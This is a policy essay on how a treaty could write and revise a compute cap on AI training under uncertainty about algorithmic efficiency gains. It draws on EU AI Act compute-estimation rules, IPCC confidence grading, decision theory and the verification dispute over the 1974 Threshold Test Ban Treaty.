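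The Commission describes two common methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed that they ran at half their peak speed and got about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they had run at 40%, the true figure would have been a fifth lower, which is still within the tolerance. The second method uses the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, it gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

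Providers must estimate their compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, and they report the figure to two significant digits. If it falls short, they must keep monitoring their compute in case it reaches the threshold later.

The definition of training compute can change a total by far more than a 30% error would. The Commission includes the compute a provider uses to generate its own private training data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But it excludes the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, as well as exploratory research that leads to better training methods. DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute of the model it learned from, so counting both models would multiply its total by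 more than 30. A treaty would have to settle such questions in its definitions, because no reasonable error tolerance could cover differences this large.

The Commission does not state a probability for the 30%. The guidelines require a provider's "best judgement", but they do not specify whether the true value should lie inside the margin in 66% of cases or 99%. The tolerance also does not change the threshold, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

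Such an error does limited harm under the AI Act, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties and a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Under a compute cap, the same error could cause a legal training run to be judged illegal, or an illegal one to be judged legal. Governments would have to decide who bears that risk. If inspectors accepted any report up to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, real runs could reach 1.3 × 10^24. To guarantee that no run within the tolerance exceeded the cap, they would have to reject reports above about 7.7 × 10^23.

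Either rule would work tolerably well, because 30% is small next to the uncertainty about *g*. At a *g* of 10, efficiency rises by 30% in about six weeks. The EU has little experience enforcing its version. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Four ways to write a revised cap

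Tolerances deal with measurement, and governments would need them whatever form the cap took. For the uncertainty about *g*, there are at least four designs. The example texts are invented and use Ho's forecast for one year:

| Design | Example text |
|---|---|
| Bare number | The cap is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. |
| Number with its probability recorded | The cap is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The technical body estimates a 70% probability that this offsets the past year's progress. |
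| Range with a rule | The cap lies between 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The Director-General chooses the value, and the lower end applies until then. |
| Probability fixed in the treaty | The cap is the highest value that has at least a 90% probability of offsetting progress since the treaty began. The technical body calculates and publishes it. |

A single number is the clearest option legally. Stating a probability beside it doesn't change developers' obligations, as long as the treaty is clear that only the number is binding. The best place for the probability is the decision that adopts the cap, or an annex to that decision, rather than the sentence that prohibits larger runs.

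A range would not work as law without a rule for choosing a number within it, since developers would treat the upper end as the cap and inspectors might apply the lower end. The rule must also be exact. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 corresponds to caps between 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. "The midpoint" could mean the ordinary average, 2.6 × 10^23, or the middle on a logarithmic scale, 10^23. The ordinary average has about a 22% probability of offsetting algorithmic progress, compared with 50% for the logarithmic midpoint.

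If the treaty fixes a probability, developers do not know the cap until the technical body publishes it. The treaty would need a publication deadline and a cap that applies if the body misses that deadline. It would also have to define the capability that the body tracks and the method for combining experts' forecasts, because these determine the result. At a probability of 90%, Ho's forecast gives a 50-fold cut and Aaron Scher's gives a 200-fold cut. A curve that averages the two forecasts gives a cut of about 110-fold.

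Governments can agree on a number for different reasons if it has no stated probability. One might believe that *g* is 20 and accept an even chance of being wrong, while another believes that *g* is 10 and wants a safety factor of two. Both would vote for a cap of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This makes a first agreement easier, but leaves no common starting point for the next revision. A government could also support a high cap without admitting that it was accepting more risk.

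A recorded probability makes that harder, because delegates who raised the cap from 2 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP would also have to lower the probability beside it from 90% to 50%. They might then press the experts to change the forecast so that the higher cap could keep the 90% probability. The technical body could protect itself by publishing a table of caps and probabilities before the negotiation, as the IPCC does with carbon budgets.

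A range gives delegates more to bargain over, since they can move either end or change the rule. They could also postpone the argument by widening the range until it included everyone's preferred number, as delegates in Brussels did with the temperature range for melting ice sheets. The Director-General would then face the pressure the delegates had avoided.

A fixed probability removes the yearly argument over the number, but governments could still try to influence who sits on the technical body, which models it tests or how much weight each forecast gets. They would gain more from this at higher probabilities, because the forecasts disagree most about extreme values of *g*. Scher's cut is twice as large as Ho's at 50%, four times as large at 90% and seven times as large at 99%.

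Every cap balances two errors. If it is too high, someone may train a dangerous model, and if it is too low, developers lose useful work for no gain in safety. Scientists can estimate the probability of each error, but which one is worse, and by how much, is a value judgment that science cannot settle.

When experts propose a bare number, they make this judgment themselves, often without telling anyone and possibly by accident. For example, a scientist who puts a best estimate of *g* into the formula has chosen a 50% probability. When governments choose a bare number, they have the authority to make the judgment, but outsiders can't see what risk they accepted.

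A table of caps and their probabilities divides the work more sensibly, because experts are responsible for the table and governments for choosing a row from it. A range with a rule for picking the cap leaves that choice to whoever wrote or applies the rule. If the lower end applies by default, the drafters have already decided that setting the cap too loose is worse than setting it too tight. If a Director-General chooses freely, one official makes a decision that the treaty's members may not accept.

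With a fixed probability, governments make the judgment once, before they know which countries or companies the resulting caps will hurt, so they are less likely to tailor the risk to their own interests. But they may not foresee what they have agreed to. A government that accepted 90% as a reasonable principle could be shocked by a cap of 4 × 10^20 FLOP two years later and might withdraw from the treaty.

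### Which design fits present estimates

A number with a stated probability would require the least change to the MIRI draft. The draft's Coalition Technical Body would publish the table, and the Executive Council would choose a cap from it and record the probability. The United States and China would each keep their veto, so they could still deadlock. But if one of them insisted on a higher cap, the other could see how much risk that would add.

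Fixing the probability in the treaty requires stronger scientific evidence. The IPCC's rules normally require high confidence for a probability distribution, and the evidence on *g* deserves only medium confidence. The result would also depend heavily on a few experts' judgment. This design would become more attractive if independent studies began to agree, so that choosing different experts no longer changed the cap severalfold. The design would also require the Council to give up its veto over individual revisions, or at least to let the calculated cap take effect unless both members rejected it.

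A range is useful in the table of evidence, where it shows how far apart the estimates are. In the legal text, it adds little beyond a recorded probability and creates a new dispute over where in the range to set the cap. A range could still help there if governments agreed on the outer limits but needed someone to respond quickly to new evidence. The Director-General could then move the cap within those limits instead of relying on the draft's emergency power, which expires after 30 days.

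### Must a legal limit be one number?

The cap that binds developers must be a single number on any given day, and anyone should be able to look it up. A lawyer could rightly object to a range or a probability there, because a training run is either legal or illegal and a developer cannot comply with a 90% probability.

All four designs can meet that requirement. A recorded probability explains the number without changing it, and a rule that uses a range or a fixed probability gives one number when applied. The carbon budgets work the same way. If governments had adopted the 67% budget for 1.5°C as law, the limit would have been exactly 400 billion tonnes.

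The objection is stronger when it concerns time. Training can take months, and a cap that falls during a run could make a lawful project illegal. A bare number has this problem as much as any other design, since governments would have to revise it too. The simplest solution is to apply the cap in force when inspectors approve the run. Approval would then need an expiry date, because a developer could otherwise collect permits under a high cap and use them later with better algorithms. At a *g* of 10, a developer with a six-month-old permit could train a model that would have needed about three times as much compute on the day of approval.

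## How hedged wording could weaken or strengthen a revised cap

Whichever form a revised cap takes, governments would see how sure the technical body was of its estimate before they voted. A finding such as "*g* is about 10 (low confidence)" could lead them to wait for better evidence, or to cut the cap further in case the true value is higher. The effect of the wording would depend largely on what happens to the cap if they cannot agree.

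### The argument that hedging weakens a cap

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments can lower the cap only by consensus.
2. A "low confidence" grade gives any government that opposes a cut a respectable reason to wait.
3. If governments do not agree, the old cap stays in force.
4. The old cap permits more capable models as efficiency gains accumulate.

If all four are true, grading honestly leads to delay, which loosens the cap. At a *g* of 10, a year's delay would let developers achieve with 10^24 FLOP what took 10^25 when governments set the cap.

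The first premise is true of MIRI's draft agreement, apart from the Director-General's 30-day emergency power. A treaty could use a different voting rule, but two rivals that must both enforce the cap are unlikely to give up their vetoes entirely.

A confidence grade only partly affects whether governments agree to a revised cap. A government with a veto can use it without giving a reason, so a low grade only makes the veto easier to defend. A high grade does not guarantee agreement either. In 2007, governments removed a "very high confidence" rating that IPCC scientists had defended. If the grade were left out, the disagreement among published studies would still be visible, and an objector could cite any of them against a figure presented as certain. The grade probably matters most to undecided governments.

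The fourth premise is the strongest, because there is very high confidence that *g* is above 1. Waiting also does the most harm when *g* is high, and an objector who cites the uncertainty has not ruled out a high *g*.

The third premise depends entirely on how governments draft the treaty.

### Changing the default

Suppose the treaty divided the cap by three every year unless the United States and China both agreed to stop. A government that wanted to stop would have to persuade the other that *g* was below 3. A "low confidence" rating would now make that harder, because no one can show that the scheduled cut is unnecessary if *g* is poorly known. The rating would also hinder a government that wanted to cut faster than the schedule.

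| If governments do not agree | Who has to persuade the others | Effect of a "low confidence" grade |
|---|---|---|
| The old cap stays | Those who want a cut | Helps those who want to wait |
| The cap falls by a fixed factor | Those who want to stop the cut or enlarge it | Helps those who accept the schedule |
| The cap expires and a much lower one applies | Those who want to keep training at the old level | Helps those who want a strict limit |

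An automatic decline can leave the cap far too loose or far too tight. Two threefold cuts lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^23. If *g* is 10, the lowered cap permits what 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have achieved at the start, so it is effectively eleven times looser, though without the cuts it would have been a hundred times looser. If *g* is 2, the lowered cap permits only what 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP would have achieved at the start, less than half of what governments originally allowed.

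Governments would also foresee who benefits from the default and fight over it when drafting the treaty. But they would have that fight only once, whereas under MIRI's draft they could repeat it at every revision.

### The argument that hedging strengthens a cap

A bare estimate of *g* leaves out the possibility that *g* is much higher, which matters most to a government worried about dangerous models. A government told only that "*g* is 10" might conclude that it should cut the cap tenfold. Anson Ho's forecast has the same central value but also gives a 10% probability that *g* is above 50, so a reader who sees the range can ask whether a tenfold cut is enough.

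How much weight this upper tail deserves depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that each factor of ten by which the cap is too high does harm *H*, and each factor of ten by which it is too low costs *B* in lost benefits. Let *p* be the probability that the cut offsets progress. Cutting a little further reduces the expected harm in proportion to (1 − *p*) × *H*, since the cap may still be too high. It raises the expected cost in proportion to *p* × *B*, since the cap may already be too low. The best cut is the one at which these are equal:

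*p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If setting the cap too high and setting it too low are equally bad, governments should choose the cut that has a 50% chance of being large enough. If a cap that is too high is nine times worse, they should choose the cut that has a 90% chance, which on Ho's forecast is fiftyfold instead of tenfold. The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the size of the error, which poorly describes a catastrophe that happens once or not at all. It still shows why the central estimate is the right basis for a cap only when the two errors are about equally bad.

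MIRI makes a similar case for low caps in general. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and MIRI compares governments to a driver in fog who should brake hard because there is a cliff ahead at an unknown distance. Uncertainty about *g* adds a second problem, since governments also don't know how fast they are approaching the danger.

A published range also makes later revisions easier to defend. Ho's 2026 guess for *g* lies outside the interval in the preprint of the 2024 study but inside the wider one in the published version. A government that had relied on the preprint would have reason to feel misled, but one that had seen the published version would already know such a value was possible. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a treaty limit.

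### Objections to letting the tail decide

The evidence is usually weakest for extreme values. The IPCC's 2021 findings on climate sensitivity, quoted in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025), are an example. The IPCC had high confidence that sensitivity is virtually certain to be above 1.5°C and likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. For *g*, the highest values come from lines through a few models, and the most extreme percentiles depend on an assumed curve. A cap set by the tail would therefore depend most on the least reliable part of the estimate.

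The objection is a good reason not to base a cap on a 99th percentile, but it does not justify ignoring the tail. A government that plans only for the central estimate is acting as if high values were impossible, and there is even less evidence for that. A middle course is to use only the probability limits that researchers can support well. They may be unable to show that *g* has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some value, but able to show that the chance is at most 10%.

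Strict caps also have drawbacks. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". In the fog analogy, an ambulance driver would have to weigh the safety of braking against the delay to the patient. A very low cap might also be impossible to enforce. One commenter on MIRI's post thought a dangerous model might need only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100 chip, and argued that governments should plan so that they don't have to enforce such a limit. Repeated cautious cuts would lead to the same problem, because they would eventually lower the cap to a level that ordinary computers could reach.

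Finally, a cautious rule gives experts who want a lower cap a reason to inflate their estimates. If the 90th percentile determines the cap, they can raise the upper end of the forecast without changing the median. This is hard to detect because experts are supposed to admit uncertainty. The technical body could discourage it by scoring old forecasts against the progress it later measured, using a formula that penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the result. Scoring would take several years to distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones, and it would work poorly for rare events.

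Opponents of a cut have a similar incentive when the old cap is the default. They benefit if experts widen the range in both directions, because they can then call the estimate too uncertain to act on.

### Standards of proof

A body that reports only what it can establish beyond serious doubt reduces its risk of making false claims but increases its risk of leaving out true ones. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, argue that climate scientists demand too much proof too often. Scientists commonly want 95% certainty before they make a claim, while a plaintiff in an American cival case usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not (above 50%). Witnesses who apply the scientific standard can therefore call a claim unproven when the evidence is strong enough to win the case.

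Their main example is a study of tropical cyclones in which Thomas Knutson and colleagues applied both standards to the same research. Using a 95% standard, meant to avoid false alarms, the team had low confidence that human activity had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. Each of the eleven researchers then judged the evidence by a standard of more than 50%, meant to avoid missing real effects. Ten concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

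The comparison is imperfect because the first conclusion concerned individual basins and the second a global average. Even so, changing the standard made a large difference without any new data.

The required level of certainty would matter at least as much for a compute cap. On Ho's forecast, a technical body that required 95% certainty before reporting an efficiency gain could say only that *g* was above 1.3. If it required 50%, it could say that *g* was above 10. If governments cut the cap only in proportion to the established gain, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 7.9 × 10^23 under the 95% standard and to 10^23 under the 50% standard.

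Lloyd and colleagues agree that a lower standard produces more false alarms, but answer that any standard trades false alarms against missed effects. They recommend reporting what the evidence supports at several standards, and deny that they want scientists to weaken their research. They also want the IPCC to use "more likely than not" routinely instead of treating it as optional.

The reply is stronger for a cap than for a court case, because a court decides a claim about one injury, while governments would revise a cap repeatedly and would lose support if they often cut it unnecessarily. But reporting several standards side by side avoids most of the problem. Governments could see that a 1.3-fold gain was almost certain and a tenfold gain had an even chance, and then choose openly which to act on.

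Lloyd and colleagues suggest that readers can treat "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not". This would cause trouble in a treaty because the IPCC removed probabilities from its confidence scale in 2010. A treaty lawyer who relied on the equivalence would be giving the grade a meaning the IPCC had not intended.

### Higher stakes and higher confidence

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes a rule for choosing under uncertainty in which the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgment needs before it plays a role in the decision. Courts apply a similar idea when they demand more proof to imprison someone than to award damages. Hill also helped propose attaching IPCC confidence levels to nested sets of probability distributions.

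In the standard Bayesian account, which Hill (2019) describes, a decision maker gives every proposition an exact probability and chooses the action with the highest expected value, however much evidence supports those probabilities. Under Hill's rule, the stakes instead determine a level of confidence, and the decision maker considers every probability distribution that the evidence has not ruled out at that level. One cautious option is to choose the action whose worst expected result across those distributions is best.

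This rule requires a compute cap, which has very high stakes, to rest on high-confidence judgments. It does not necessarily favour waiting, because a reassuring judgment about *g* can also have weak support. For example, the technical body might have high confidence that the probability of *g* exceeding 10 is at most 33%, but only medium confidence in the more reassuring judgment that it is at most 10%.

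Suppose too that keeping the cap does 5 units of harm if *g* exceeds 10 and none otherwise, while a large cut does 1 unit of harm if *g* is 10 or less. If medium confidence is enough, the worst expected harm from keeping the cap is 10% of 5, or 0.5 units. The worst expected harm from cutting is 1 unit, which occurs if there is no chance that *g* exceeds 10. Governments should therefore keep the cap. If the stakes require high confidence, the 10% limit no longer applies, and the worst expected harm from keeping the cap rises to 33% of 5, or about 1.7 units. Governments should then make the cut.

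In this example, demanding more confidence leads to a stricter cap, because the judgment that made waiting look safe fails the test. The result depends on how much harm each choice does. If keeping the cap did only 2 units of harm, it would remain the better choice at both levels of confidence. If a large cut did more harm than keeping the cap, the rule could instead favour caution about cutting.

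Who bears the burden of proof also depends on what people regard as the status quo. A government that opposes a cut can say that the cap is existing law and that anyone who wants to change it must justify the change. Its opponent can reply that the treaty was meant to limit capability, and that leaving the cap at the same number permits more capable models every month. The second view fits a compute cap better, since governments would have chosen 10^24 FLOP only as a proxy for what a model can do. They could settle the matter by stating in the treaty that revisions are meant to hold the permitted capability constant.

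Hill's rule also suggests taking smaller steps. Medium-confidence findings could be enough for a modest cut that governments can reverse after six months, because the stakes are lower than for a fiftyfold cut lasting several years.

The method is still under discussion. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, investigates how IPCC findings could be used in a formal decision model. One published comment recommended against adopting their account of confidence, and they defended it in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025). No government is known to have set a legal limit this way.

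### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a numerical limit, but governments could measure compliance only roughly because they were uncertain about the size of each explosion. With a compute cap, the uncertainty would mostly be about where to set the limit. Officials would still face a similar question about what an uncertain estimate entitled them to conclude.

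According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Secretary of Defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three, so the science of measurement did not determine the limit.

American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the waves it sent through the Earth. They measured the magnitude *M* and used this formula to find the yield *q* in kilotons:

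*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* came from explosions of known size, mainly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet test sites transmits them well. Without a correction, Soviet tests look too large. The Nevada formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well.

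Officials described the remaining error as a "factor of two". For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300.

The US Air Force, which monitored Soviet tests, at first reported several well above the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Because the correction applies to a logarithm, halving it has a large effect. If the full correction divides an estimate by 3.75, as the Alaskan test required, half of it divides by only about 1.9, and a 150-kiloton test is estimated at 290 kilotons. The correct adjustment for the Soviet sites may have been smaller, but halving it would still have produced overestimates.

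The panel had put its caution into the estimate itself, and officials then used the estimate as evidence of cheating. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report that called the evidence "ambiguous" and said the government had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). The report nevertheless found that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty, without defining "likely" as a probability. In early 1987 Reagan let the finding stand while officials reviewed the methods behind it, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

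Independent specialists disagreed. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), it reported that about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts applied the same methods. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above the limit.

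Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same factor-of-two uncertainty. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought the measurements were accurate enough, because repeated cheating would show up and a single large test would bring little military advantage. Sceptics, whose case appears in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, thought the uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable. In 1987 a Pentagon official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. This was possible but improbable, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were random, three such tests had about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all doing so.

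The last calculation would not work if every estimate shared the same error, as the mistaken bias correction shows. Estimates of *g* that rely on the same database share any errors in it, and averaging the estimates would not remove those errors.

How officials stated uncertainty could also make a method look better or worse. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a range of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons could describe a method with a factor-of-1.3 error at 95% confidence, a factor of 1.5 at 80%, or a factor of two at 50%. It called the choice of confidence level arbitrary. If a technical body changed its confidence level between revisions, its knowledge of *g* could appear to improve when it had not.

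The two countries settled most of the dispute by improving their measurements. In 1988 they observed tests at each other's sites. American scientists estimated yields on the spot by tracking the shock wave as it crushed a cable in a nearby hole. They estimated 155 to 163 kilotons for one American test, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists far away estimated 140. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that let each side measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, and inspect the test site if the planned yield exceeded 35. The treaty finally entered into force that December.

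Calibration also lowered the estimates for past Soviet tests. By February 1990 the US government had dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests were too large. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation. The committee could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times.

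Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Both men had been involved in the debate, van der Vink as director of the congressional study and Paine as an employee of an environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said some in the government welcomed time-consuming work on verification because it slowed progress towards a ban. The Senate committee's finding also supports their view that the original accusations were too strong.

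The uncertainty affected the existing limit and the proposed ban so differently because of the default. Both countries said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit even before ratification, and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. Arguments about measurement therefore left the limit in place but helped to prevent a lower one. A compute cap that stayed fixed during 14 years of such argument would lose most of its effect, because the capability it permits keeps rising.

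### Drafting choices

The effect of hedged wording depends mostly on what happens to the cap when the Council disagrees. MIRI's draft keeps the old cap in that case, so hedged findings would probably weaken the cap. If the cap instead fell on a schedule by default, hedged findings would have the opposite effect. Dividing the cap by three each year would be a moderate starting point, since Ho's forecast gives an 83% probability that *g* is above 3. But *g* could fall below 3 once the treaty stopped training runs from growing, so the Council would need the power to slow the schedule if measurements showed this.

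Arms control offers a partial model. In 1990 Senator John Glenn supported a plan to lower the limit on nuclear tests to about 15 kilotons, and then in stages to 1 kiloton. Each side would have had to show that it could monitor the next limit before that limit took effect, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted a lower limit. A treaty on compute could keep the stages but let each cut take effect unless the technical body found that efficiency had risen more slowly than the schedule assumed.

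Governments should also fix the required probability before they see the estimate. In the test-ban dispute, American officials accepted a factor-of-two error in 1974, but by 1988 they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy they claimed for the new on-site method. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed the officials had chosen the figure to match the method. Without an agreed probability for a compute cap, opponents of a cut could ask for 95% certainty that *g* was high, which on Ho's forecast would justify a 1.3-fold cut, while supporters could ask for 95% certainty that the cap was low enough, which would justify a 79-fold cut.

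IPCC grades belong in the technical assessment rather than in the text of the cap. If the treaty lowered the cap only when the body had "high confidence" in an efficiency gain, one word would decide whether developers could train larger models. Governments would press the authors over that word much harder than they did in 2007, when nothing binding depended on it. The authors might also skew their grades to get the cap they wanted, as the Air Force panel skewed its correction. The body should publish its best estimate without a safety margin, and governments should add the margin through the probability they choose.

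A grade could still have a modest legal role in setting the date of the next review. If the body had low confidence in its estimate, governments could be required to review the cap after three months instead of a year. An objector would then gain little by arguing for a lower grade, because the scheduled cut would go ahead and the next review would come sooner.
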